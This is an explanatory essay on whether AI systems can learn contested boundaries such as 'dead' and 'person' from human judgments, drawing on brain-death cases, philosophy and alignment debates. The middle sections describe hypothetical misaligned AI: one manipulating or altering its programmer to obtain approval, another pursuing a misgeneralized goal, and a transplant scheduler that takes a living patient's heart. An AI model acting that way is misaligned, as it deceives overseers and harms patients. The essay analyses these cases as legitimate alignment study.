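# Can AI Systems Learn Contested Moral Boundaries from Human Judgments? Evidence from the Definitions of Death and Personhood

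## The question, and the medical and technical terms it needs

A mechanical ventilator can keep oxygen reaching the heart of a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. The skin stays warm, the chest rises and falls, and the heart may keep beating for weeks or months. Doctors and courts in most of the world count this patient as dead, but many relatives do not, and a substantial number of philosophers, lawyers and physicians share their doubts. "Dead" and "person" are boundary concepts, meaning categories whose edges determine how others may treat someone or something. Developers now teach AI systems such concepts largely from human judgments, using cases that people have labeled or answers that people have ranked. This works only if the judgments agree closely enough, and stay stable long enough, for a system to learn where the boundary is. Death and personhood are a good test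 because doctors, judges and legislators have argued publicly over both for more than half a century and recorded what they decided and how.

In February 2025, doctors at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta found blood clots in the brain of Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse who was more than eight weeks pregnant, and declared her brain-dead. The hospital kept her on a ventilator for over three months, until surgeons delivered a boy weighing 1 pound 13 ounces in June. According to KFF Health News' *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia*, Smith then came off the ventilator "and died". In ordinary English, her death could mean either the declaration in February or what happened after she came off the ventilator in June, so a reader who wanted a single date of death from the article would have to pick one.

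The question "Is this patient dead?" would have meant different things to different people that spring. A biologist might hear it as asking whether a human organism was still functioning as a whole. A lawyer would hear a question about civil status, which determines whether her heirs can inherit and whether a surgeon who removes her heart commits homicide. A neurologist would want to know whether the bedside examination met the accepted medical standard. The hospital had to decide what its staff could now do to her body, and the diagnosis did little to settle that. Georgia's attorney general, Chris Carr, held that nothing in the state's abortion law required doctors to keep a woman on life support after brain death. But Ed Setzler, the state senator who wrote that law, thought the hospital had acted appropriately.

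In an earlier Texas case, the word "dead" decided the outcome. A Fort Worth hospital believed state law forbade it to take Marlise Munoz off life support. Munoz, a paramedic, was brain-dead and had been 14 weeks pregnant when she collapsed. Her family argued that the law could not apply to a woman who was legally dead. Lupkin (2014) reported in *Judge Orders Pregnant Texas Woman Off Life Support* that the judge agreed, wrote "Mrs. Munoz is dead", and ordered the hospital to disconnect her.

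### Brain death, coma and the vegetative state

The higher brain, chiefly the cerebral cortex, supplies the content of consciousness (perception, thought and awareness). The brainstem, below it, drives breathing, regulates wakefulness and controls reflexes such as the pupil's response to light. In brain death, both have permanently stopped working, and the patient can't breathe without a machine. In a vegetative state, which neurologists now prefer to call "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome", the higher brain is severely damaged but the brainstem still works. The patient breathes unaided, sleeps and wakes, and may cough or move the eyes, but shows no detectable awareness. A patient in a coma has closed eyes and can't be woken, but the brainstem may retain much of its function, and many such patients recover.

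| Condition | Awareness | Sleep-wake cycles | Breathing without a machine | Usual legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | None | None | None | Dead |
| Coma | None | None | Sometimes | Alive |
| Vegetative state | None detectable | Present | Present | Alive |

Older texts use "coma" for more than one of the conditions in these rows. French neurologists in 1959 called brain death *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, and the Harvard committee that proposed it as a criterion of death in 1968 called it "irreversible coma". As late as the early 1980s, *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, by Bernat, Culver, and Gert, described vegetative patients as permanently comatose. Training data drawn from a few decades of medical prose would therefore include the word "coma" for all three conditions, even though brain death is legally death and the other two are not.

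### Concept, criterion and test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* credits the neurologist Bernat, the psychiatrist Culver and the philosopher Gert with the standard way of sorting the debate into three levels. The concept is what death is, which they defined as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. The criterion is the bodily condition that shows death has occurred, which they took to be permanent loss of function in the entire brain. The tests are the examinations that detect that condition, in which doctors check for responses, brainstem reflexes and any attempt to breathe. They left the concept mainly to philosophy, the criterion to law and medicine, and the tests to medicine alone. The New York State Task Force's *Determination of Death* (1986) turned the scheme into three questions for the public: which loss is so essential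 that anyone who suffers it is dead, which physiological standard should mark that loss, and which procedures show that a patient meets the standard.

Bernat and colleagues illustrated the difference between a criterion of death and a test for it with the example of a person flattened by a steamroller. Anyone can see that the person is dead without considering the brain, but being flattened is not a criterion of death, because a criterion must be both necessary and sufficient, and most people die in other ways. They argued that the heartbeat fails as a criterion for similar reasons. Loss of *spontaneous* heartbeat and breathing is not sufficient, because a patient with an iron lung and a pacemaker may be awake and talking. Loss of *artificially supported* circulation is not necessary, because a patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped functioning is, in their view, already dead. The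 first argument is hard to reject, but the second persuades only those who accept that brain death is death, which is the point in dispute. Their target was the Uniform Determination of Death Act, the model US state law of 1981, which accepts either a circulatory or a brain criterion.

Capron and Kass (1972), in *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death*, distinguished four levels: a basic concept, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests or procedures. They used the extra level to advise legislators. They thought a statute should set only the general physiological standards, because the other three levels are either too general or too specific for legislation.

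People can fight at any of these levels. In 2026 the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old who had drowned in a hotel pool, sued Texas Children's Hospital to stop its doctors from testing her for brain death. *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (Ma, 2026) reports that state leaders and anti-abortion groups took the family's side. A judge granted a temporary injunction. Some weeks later the girl came off life support and died, as the family announced in ABC13 Houston's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026). While the injunction stood, doctors could not test whether she met the criterion, so the dispute itself would have left her without a label in a set of labeled cases.

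Values affect even the level of tests, which looks the most technical. The medical *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981) required tests to eliminate errors that classify a living person as dead, but only to minimize errors that classify a dead person as alive. Most people would endorse that asymmetry, but it reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, and facts about the brain cannot settle that.

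### What depends on the words

Much of the pressure on the definition of death comes from transplant surgery. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from people who are already dead, and taking the organs must not cause the death. KFF Health News described the kind of case the rule guards against. Federal investigators found that, over four years, medical providers working with a Kentucky organ donation nonprofit had planned to take organs from 73 patients despite signs of neurological activity. None of those operations went ahead. The rule also gives people a motive to change the definition of death, since doing so changes who can be a donor. A contributor to The Hastings Center's *Ethics and Brain Injury* alleges that an international definition replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" so that donation after the heart stops could still comply with the rule.

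People can still dispute what happens to a patient's body after the patient meets the rule for death. Doctors in Dallas declared Emanise Timothee, 38, dead by neurological criteria at 2:10 p.m. on November 17, 2026. She had joined New York's donor registry ten years earlier. Her family opposed donation, and the hospital refused to proceed without a court order, so the local transplant agency sued to keep her on the ventilator, according to The Dallas Focal's *Transplant Agency Sues Baylor Scott & White* (2026). Cedar News' *Brain-dead woman court ordered to stay on life support* (2026) reported that she would remain on support until a December hearing.

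"Person" has at least three uses. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law, and legislators can grant it for some purposes and withhold it for others. Georgia's abortion law, which classes "unborn children" as persons, changes how courts calculate child support and lets a parent claim a fetus as a dependent on state taxes. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake, regardless of legal status. Many philosophers use "person" more narrowly, for a being with self-awareness, reason and moral agency. Bernat and colleagues used roughly this psychological sense when they wrote that vegetative patients have lost their personhood but are alive. They added that "died" means the same thing in "Mr. Jones died" and "the dog died", so death cannot be the loss of something only persons have.

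### How a model learns a category

Suppose a hospital turns its records into a list of cases. Each case has features, such as pulse, breathing, response to pain and pupil reflexes, and a label, which is the human answer "dead" or "alive". A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Nobody gives it a written rule for sorting the cases. Instead, a training program feeds it one case after another, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. If training goes well, the model also gives the right label for cases that were not on the list.

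Preference-based training, which developers use for most chatbots, starts from a different kind of judgment. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a scoring model, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The data need not include the label "dead". For example, a rater might compare two replies to a daughter who asks whether her father, who is on a ventilator, is dead. The rater may prefer one reply because it states the law correctly, because it is gentler, or because it avoids taking a position. The scoring model is given the choice but not the reason, so a chatbot can learn from thousands of such choices how to talk about the boundary without learning where people draw it.

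Both methods have to generalize, either to patients who resemble those in the records or, which is harder, to patients whose features have never occurred in that combination. Before ventilators came into use in the 1950s, breathing, heartbeat and brain function failed within minutes of one another. The rules "dead when the heart stops" and "dead when the brain stops" would both have matched practically every hospital record, but they give different labels to a patient like Smith. Bernat and colleagues wrote that such patients present "problems of labeling" because they have some but not all of the traditional marks of death. In their view, the technology had exposed the lack of a precise definition of death without changing the concept. They still thought it was right to define death as the end of the organism as a whole, because that is far closer to what people had always meant. They may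 be right, but they reached that view by asking what the old signs had been evidence *for*, and a list of labeled cases does not contain the answer.

### Why labels differ, and which answer one wants

Suppose a hundred people judge a brain-dead patient and seventy answer "dead". The split could have four causes. Some of the thirty may be wrong, perhaps because they confused brain death with a vegetative state, or because a physician overlooked a sedative that causes unresponsiveness. Better instructions and a second opinion would fix that. Others may have answered a different question, about the heartbeat when the researcher meant the law, and a clearer question would fix that. A third group may understand the facts and the question and still disagree. Philosophers who hold that a human being dies when the capacity for consciousness is gone count a permanently vegetative patient as dead,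 but Bernat and colleagues do not, and another scan would not resolve the disagreement. Finally, the answers may come from different decades. A doctor who answered "alive" in 1960 and another who answered "dead" in 1990 can both have correctly reported the accepted usage of the time, so dating their labels matters more than correcting them.

The four look identical in a spreadsheet, and sorting them is not neutral. In the early 1980s Bernat and colleagues observed that most laypeople still judged death by heartbeat and breathing, while most physicians had come to judge it by the brain. They described this as a gap in medical understanding, which treats the lay answers as errors. Someone who rejects the brain criterion would treat the same answers as disagreement, and a developer who "cleans" the data has to choose between these two views.

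The evidence a model needs also depends on what it is supposed to learn. One possible target is what a given population says at a given time. Labels are the right evidence for that, provided the developer specifies whose answers count and keeps minority answers in the record. Another possible target is the law, for which the statute and the rulings under it are better evidence than a thousand lay opinions. The law can differ between states. Officials declared Jahi McMath dead in California in 2013, on neurological grounds, and again in New Jersey in 2018, when her circulation and breathing had ceased.

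The remaining target is what is right, and people disagree about what would make an answer correct. The philosophical part of the encyclopedia article *Death, Definition and Determination of* treats the definition of death as a human choice, based on religious, cultural and philosophical values, to count a particular loss as death. The contributor to The Hastings Center calls death a scientific reality, and Bernat, Culver and Gert thought it a biological concept. If they are right, labels are evidence about a fact, and even unanimous labels could be mistaken. If death is partly a choice, labels record how people have chosen, and collecting more of them tells a developer more about those people but not whose choice should govern. So the answer to whether an AI system can learn the boundary may differ for common usage, the law of a given state, and what is right.

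## Arguments about whether examples can fix a value-laden boundary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that labeled examples cannot convey a concept like "dead". His argument centered on poisons and predated today's chatbots by more than a decade.

### Two poisons and a damaged brain

Nobody can tell just by looking that hemlock is a poison and a carrot is not. People find out by seeing what happens to someone who takes a dose. Roughly, then, a substance is a fatal poison if a person who takes it ends up in a state that people call "dead". When it is unclear whether that person counts as dead, it is also unclear whether the substance was fatal, even though a corpse and a healthy person are easy to tell apart.

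Yudkowsky then imagined two poisons. One makes a kidney wither, which is dangerous but not fatal because people can live with one kidney. The other kills nearly all the neurons in the brain, sparing only enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing while a hospital feeds it. His imagined respondent calls this one fatal, because someone without a brain is dead. Both poisons ruin an organ, and Yudkowsky argued that predicting the future doesn't require putting them in different classes. People separate them because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney. He called a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it, though "value-dependent" is a plainer term.

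The respondent's answer is less obvious than it sounds. The brain poison would leave its victim in something like a vegetative state, which the law counts as alive, so the poison isn't fatal in the legal sense of "dead". This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because he had meant the poison to be the easy case.

Yudkowsky's hard case was "Terry", whose name alludes to Terri Schiavo, the Florida woman whose husband and parents fought in court over her feeding tube. Terry's cerebral cortex has turned mostly to fluid, but her body still breathes. Yudkowsky thought that if someone removed and burned her brain while machines kept her body going, everyone would have to say that the person had died. Terry's actual condition is somewhere between that and health. A doctor could predict the result of every scan and blood test and still not know whether withdrawing her life support would be murder, because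 test results bear on that question only once people agree which facts matter morally. Yudkowsky therefore rejected both the claim that Terry simply is a person because she has human DNA and the claim that she simply isn't one because her cortex is gone. He thought both presented a moral position as a factual one.

One step in this argument needs qualifying, because even an observer with no stake in human welfare would have reason to distinguish losing a brain from losing a kidney. Losing a brain changes almost everything the observer might want to predict about someone, such as whether she will speak or recognize her children, while losing a kidney changes much less. Prediction could lead that observer to a class like "patients who will never respond again," but it takes somebody's values to make that class the boundary of murder.

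### Paperclips, smiles and "ask me"

People can easily test a doubtful paperclip by seeing whether it holds papers together. That test is good enough because nobody values paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that does. Its programmer shows it labeled examples of paperclips and of near misses such as staples and glue sticks, checks that it sorts new objects as she would, and then makes the learned concept its goal. Later the AI becomes far more powerful and works out how to build molecule-sized paperclip shapes. If the programmer had seen these, she would have hesitated and then decided that they weren't real paperclips. But nobody had thought of them, so no label covers them, and no experiment on the shapes can show what she would have decided.

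The AI could instead ask her and treat her "yes" as the definition. Yudkowsky's only reply to this was a hint to look again at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". Each is another category she would have to teach, with its own unlabeled edge cases. It may not count as asking if the AI words the question so that she is bound to agree, and the person answering may not count as "me" if the AI has first altered her brain. A powerful system that aims at a "yes" has an incentive to find whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. The same gap would appear in a hospital rule that a patient is dead "when the doctors say so", which leaves open which doctors decide, after what examination, and whether the transplant surgeon may be one of them. Asking also assumes that the person has an answer, and many people who think about Terry find that they don't.

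In *Magical Categories*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky applied the argument to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognize happiness from human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build what those machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Yudkowsky warned that a machine built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about drama than truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning (a general framework for training systems with rewards) with one particular kind of neural network. He also argued that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than people do, and so would not make a mistake that any person would avoid.

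Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether they belong in the same category. A superintelligence can distinguish a molecular smiley from a human face, but it can also distinguish one human face from another, and neither difference determines what counts as a smile. He argued that Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting artworks might say just as confidently that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate how many of their values shape a concept, because they apply those values without noticing. He also thought they wrongly assume that a classification they would find stupid must look stupid to any intelligent system.

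He added a well-known story that he could not trace and that may not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks. It then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

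His example about death is more radical because the data doesn't contain the right rule at all. Suppose a developer trains an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. No matter how many pictures there are, they can't show whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support is murder. Nobody who labeled an ancient Greek as living or dead had to consider a body that goes on breathing after most of the brain has decayed, so the labels contain no information about how to classify one.

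That reasoning is sound for Greek pictures and for hospital records from before ventilators. It is much weaker for the text that developers use to train language models, because that text includes long arguments about ventilators, feeding tubes and brain scans. A model trained on it can learn from the arguments as well as the verdicts.

### The case for categories that learners share

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the enormous number of rules that could fit any set of examples. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks that learners in practice consider very few of them. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he stated it in a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 15), is that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same categories, that these are mostly the categories humans already use, and that they summarize the small amount of information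 about a thing that still matters at a distance. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to someone across the field, because noise wipes out that information, but the tree's height may well matter. A learner with limited memory does best to keep only the summary.

Wentworth's favorite evidence is how children learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice can soon pick out other apples. She could not do this if she had to rule out every other way of grouping images one at a time, so something must have narrowed the options before she heard the word.

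Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when such agreement is guaranteed. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, which plays the role of a concept. Alice wants to be sure that her concept, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She wants this to hold whatever concept Bob uses, as long as it fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

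- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once Alice knows Λ, seeing X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Bob's concept also makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must contain anything they have in common. If each of them determines Λ, then they have Λ in common, so Bob's concept contains it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his concept, so Alice can't have her guarantee unless each one alone determines Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of such a Λ. Any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another.

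The redundancy condition closely fits the history of defining death, though Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss it. Let X₁ be the state of the heart and lungs and X₂ the state of the brain. Before ventilators, a doctor could tell from either one whether a patient was dead, which helps explain how people with very different theories of death could agree on practically every case. With a ventilator, the heart and lungs can keep functioning after the brain has stopped, so redundancy fails.

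The theorem allows for small errors, measured as an average. Suppose one in a thousand patients with a heartbeat is dead by the brain standard. Knowing that a patient's heart is beating then leaves only about 0.01 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the patient is dead by that standard. Alice and Bob could therefore come very close to meeting the conditions and agree about nearly every patient, yet disagree about all those who are brain-dead.

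Wentworth does not claim that natural categories have sharp edges. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked him about whales, he answered that a whale is at the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs among the mammals. Grouping it with fish is more useful for studying body shape, while grouping it with mammals is more useful for studying metabolism or genes. A cluster can have a clear center, and clear dimensions along which its members vary, without a clear dividing line. Biologists can work with such clusters, but a surgeon under the dead donor rule needs a dividing line because the law must classify the donor as dead or alive before the operation begins.

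Some early evidence from language models supports the hypothesis for the central cases of a category. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early models, BERT and ELMo, using a simple classifier that sorted their internal representations into unnamed subclasses. Some of these subclasses matched familiar categories, including whether a name refers to a person. The models had apparently learned a form of the concept of personhood without labels for it. But distinguishing "Marie Curie" from "Paris" has little bearing on how to classify a fetus or a patient in a vegetative state.

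Wentworth had already extended the idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He pointed out that networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal signal for "tree", and he put the chance that they would also develop a simple representation of human values at about 70 percent. Labels would then only need to point to a concept the system already had. He still gave only about a 10 percent chance that the whole route would lead to a well-behaved AI. Labels record what raters approve of, which is not quite what people value, and a system with enough clean data might learn to model the raters instead of human values.

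He later narrowed the claim, saying that the things people care about are natural categories but that he was agnostic about whether human values themselves are. The difference matters for defining death. Hearts, brains, breathing and awareness are all plausible natural categories, and a model could represent all of them well without having any basis for choosing which loss counts as death.

Zack Davis, a writer on the philosophy of language, argued in 2021 that people are less free to draw category boundaries than they think. If blue egg-shaped objects contain the metal vanadium and red cubes don't, anyone who counts a few red cubes as "blue eggs" will drill for vanadium that isn't there. Davis thinks that people who insist on an awkward boundary are giving up accuracy for some other goal, often to keep others from predicting well, and he compares this to lying. A critic replied that an awkward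 boundary deceives nobody if its user announces it openly. Davis accepts that the best category depends on what someone wants to predict, and claims only that the data determine the boundary once that is chosen.

Davis's account rules out some definitions of death. A doctor who called every coma patient dead would be predicting, wrongly, that none of them would wake. But "will this heart be beating tomorrow?" and "will this patient ever be aware again?" are both good predictive questions, and the first groups a brain-dead patient on a ventilator with the living while the second groups the same patient with the dead. Under Davis's account, the only way to choose between them is to ask what the category is for. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, but he would add that with death, the choice of purpose is usually the moral question itself.

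### Knowing a concept and acting on it

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had made part of Yudkowsky's problem much easier. He acknowledged that MIRI's researchers had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. He thought they had expected difficulty writing those values down in a form that people could inspect and use. He believed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to doing this, because someone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment in plain words that was nearly as reliable as an average person's. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, put the molecular smiley question to a language model, and it answered as a person would.

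Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part was getting a system to *prefer* it. This is consistent with *Magical Categories*, even though that essay described the real problem as one of communication, of "transmitting category boundaries" that training data can't fully specify. In the paperclip story, the programmer fixes the AI's goal early, using whatever concept the AI has learned by then. Much later the AI can predict that she would reject the molecular paperclips, but its goal doesn't refer to her opinion, so the prediction doesn't change what it does.

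Another participant in the debate compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The participant argued that this is also an easy way to get a human judgment, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A defender of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Turner objected that people who say a model only predicts human preferences, and doesn't share them, should say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

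An AI system can remain capable in a new setting while visibly pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave what it describes as the first experimental demonstrations of this. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. The experiment doesn't show a system that knows the right goal and ignores it, because nothing suggests that the agent had ever learned that the coin was the goal.

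A better test for a boundary concept would compare a model's answers with its behavior when crossing the boundary is rewarded. For example, a program that schedules transplants might be scored on the number completed. It might correctly answer that a patient in a vegetative state is alive. If it then lists her heart as available, its knowledge of the concept is not guiding its behavior. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI in the exchange, stated the reply in a form that could be tested this way. He granted that current models care about human preferences in some sense, but said the issue was whether more powerful systems would continue to do so in new situations and under strong pressure to optimize. The reply succeeds in this form, because correct answers to questions are weak evidence about conduct under pressure.

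This objection doesn't defeat Barnett's argument for every use. A chatbot that only explains the law of death to a family needs understanding more than it needs robust motives. But Barnett's argument has a different weakness here because he measures success against an average person. That standard is reasonable for patients about whom nearly everyone agrees. People disagree about brain death, so the model has no average judgment to match. It can report the disagreement or hide it by siding with the majority.

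### Concepts whose edges stay open

Philosophers had described such concepts decades earlier, and they disagree about what makes them open. Each account implies something different about what a learner could obtain from examples.

In 1956 W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested", with art and democracy among his examples. People use such a word to credit someone with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people rank the parts differently while knowing that others reject their ranking. Gallie thought that arguments could improve each side's position but no neutral principle would end the dispute. An AI system could learn the rival uses, the reasons for each, and the examples that all sides accept from the record of such a dispute, but it could not learn which use is correct. If it averaged the uses, it might arrive at one that nobody holds. "Person"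 fits Gallie's account fairly well because people use it to claim respect for someone, but "dead" fits badly because people don't regard being dead as an achievement.

In 1945, Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the possibility that an unforeseen case will turn up that a word's rules don't cover, however exact they are. It applies to almost any word for things in the world. He asked what people would say of an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. The meaning of "cat" doesn't settle the matter, because nobody made a rule for such cases. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by stating a word's rules more exactly. A learner could therefore match human usage on every case so far and still have no rule for the next unforeseen case, because the people it learned from have no rule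 either. In the 1950s, the patient on a ventilator was such a case for the word "dead". Values are not the only source of unclear boundaries, since nothing moral depends on whether people call Waismann's animal a cat.

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into legal theory. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it isn't clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued in 1961 that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are indefinite for cases they never pictured. When such a case arises, a judge has to choose between competing interests, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. Before the ruling, a learner could estimate what the judge will probably decide, but it couldn't learn the answer from earlier cases, because there isn't one yet. The ruling would give it one new label. A developer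 who wants the legal meaning of "dead" would have to give that label special weight, which a training method that counts all labels equally won't do.

Winston Chiong applied a related idea to death in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his approach treats death as a cluster of features, including unconsciousness, the absence of heartbeat and of any effort to breathe, the loss of integrated bodily functions, and physical decay. An organism with all of these features is certainly dead, but no shorter list is both necessary and sufficient. Chiong considered consciousness so central that it may be enough on its own to make something alive, so a severed head kept conscious by machines might count as alive. Less central features may not be enough even in combination, since a robot can be complex and responsive without being alive.

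Of these accounts, Chiong's suits a statistical learner best, because such a system also weighs many features without a strict definition. But if heartbeat and brain function always fail together in the records, no amount of such data will show how much weight each one carries. The weights also don't determine where to draw the line between life and death. Chiong rejected some standards because their results were absurd. A higher-brain standard would count breathing patients in a vegetative state as dead, and a heart-lung standard could in principle count someone still conscious as dead. He favored the whole-brain standard partly because it was practical, which is a reason about policy rather than patients' features. Critics reply that some definition of death is adequate, or that the failure to find one so far doesn't prove that none exists.

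Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *'Death' is Like 'Health'*, doubts that there is a single truth about death. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who concluded that no single theory of health could capture its biological, moral, political and personal importance. Blumenthal-Barby thinks the same is true of death, and she recommends asking which definition is most helpful for a given context and goal. Other writers had already proposed separate lines between life and death for organ donation, life insurance and decisions to stop treatment. Opponents reply that people understand life and death as mutually exclusive, and that families would struggle with the news that a grandmother was partly dead.

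If Blumenthal-Barby is right, the label "dead" is incomplete on its own, and a developer should also record the purpose for which it was applied. A model could then learn which definition people use for which purpose, but not what to do when purposes conflict over one patient, as when a transplant team needs a definition that counts the patient as dead earlier and the family wants one that does so later. She recommends settling such conflicts through open discussion with patients, families, clinicians and lawmakers. Until that discussion takes place, a model has nothing from which to learn how to resolve them.

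### Extending a concept when its features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on what a system should do when features that always occurred together separate. He calls the separation "model splintering" and the remedy "concept extrapolation". *CoinRun* (2023) defines concept extrapolation as safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments. One method is to train several models that all fit the old examples but rely on different features, then compare them on new, unlabeled data. *CoinRun* reports that a proprietary algorithm of this general kind solved the misplaced-coin problem.

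If the method were applied to hospital records from before ventilators, it might produce one model that relies on the heart and another that relies on the brain. The two models would classify the first ventilated patient without brain function differently, which would mark her as a case for people to decide. This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. In his example, the programmer never labeled the molecular paperclips because she never thought of them. A system that kept several interpretations of its goal might have shown them to her before acting, but only if one of those interpretations happened to exclude them.

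However, finding the question is easier than answering it. The video game's developers already knew they wanted the coin, so they could tell which model was right. The doctors who first saw ventilated patients without brain function had no such answer to consult, so someone still had to decide which feature mattered.

### What each view predicts

These positions make different predictions about the history of a boundary, about surveys of the public, and about the behavior of trained models.

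| View | History | Surveys | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge depends on values (Yudkowsky) | New technology starts disputes that more facts don't end, and the line moves with what people want to do | Well-informed people disagree along moral and religious lines | Models agree on ordinary cases, but the line moves with the values of the people who supply the labels |
| The edge follows structure in the world (Wentworth, Davis) | Societies with different aims arrive at the same few candidate lines | Agreement is strong on central cases and improves when the question states a purpose | Separately trained models represent the same features and candidate lines |
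| Models already grasp the concept (Barnett) | No clear prediction | People's answers are consistent enough to serve as a standard | Models match human judgments even on unfamiliar cases, without special training |
| The edge is open until someone decides (Waismann, Hart, Blumenthal-Barby) | Authorities settle hard cases by decision, and new cases reopen them | The same person draws different lines for different purposes | Models describe the rival positions well, but their single answers shift with the wording |

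Much of the available evidence does not distinguish between these views, because all of them imply that people will agree about a corpse and argue about a warm body on a ventilator. A better experiment would describe the same patient to two groups and change only the consequences of calling the patient "dead", such as whether surgeons may then take the heart. If both groups give the same answers, that is evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If their answers differ, labels collected for one purpose are unsafe to use for another, even when every rater has understood the facts. A similar historical test is to check whether countries without transplant programs, which had less to gain from declaring death earlier, also adopted the brain standard.

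## What a learning system extracts from divided, incomplete and changing labels

Labels for a word like "dead" can conflict, be incomplete or change over time, and each problem affects the trained model differently. Small invented examples are enough to show how.

### Divided labels

Suppose 81 percent of people call a patient dead and 19 percent call her alive. Most classifiers output a probability for each label, and developers usually train them with log loss. The penalty on each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the person chose, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. If q is the probability the model gives to "dead", its average penalty for this patient is

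L(q) = −0.81 ln q − 0.19 ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.99 the penalty is 0.88, and at q = 0.5 it is 0.69. The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.81/q = 0.19/(1 − q), so q = 0.81. For any split, log loss likewise pushes a model toward the share of people who chose each label. The minimum penalty here is still 0.49 because people disagree, and asking more of them does not change it.

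A developer who wants a single verdict can take a majority vote on each case before training. The target then becomes "dead" with certainty, and the model disagrees with 19 percent of people, however many vote. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that the full split is the correct target where annotators legitimately disagree. In their tests on three datasets, models trained on the split came 13 to 32 percent closer to it than models trained on majority labels, with no significant loss of accuracy. The restriction to legitimate disagreement matters because a model trained on the split also learns any factual mistakes behind it.

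The pooled figure also doesn't show which groups disagree. If 95 percent of one group and 67 percent of another group of equal size answer "dead", the pooled share is (0.95 + 0.67)/2 = 0.81, the same as in a uniform population where 81 percent give that answer. Suppose a hospital then uses the model in a city where four-fifths of the people belong to the second group. The share there is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.67, or about 0.73, but the model still outputs 0.81. If the developer had recorded each rater's group, the model could have learned the two shares separately, but this works only for groups the developer thought to record.

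### Combinations missing from the record

Heartbeat, unaided breathing and brain function are three signs of life. Each is either present or lost, which makes eight combinations. Before ventilators separated these signs, doctors in practice had to label only two combinations, all present ("alive") and all lost ("dead"). A complete rule must label all eight as "alive" or "dead". The doctors' labels settle two and leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit them perfectly. With a fourth sign, 16,384 rules would fit.

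Many of the 64 rules are absurd. One counts a patient as dead when only breathing has stopped, but as alive again when brain function stops too. A developer could exclude such rules by requiring that losing a further function never turns a dead patient into a living one, which would leave eighteen rules. For a brain-dead patient on a ventilator, who has a heartbeat but neither of the other signs, thirteen of these rules give "dead" and five give "alive". This majority has no medical meaning because it only reflects the number of ways to combine three signs.

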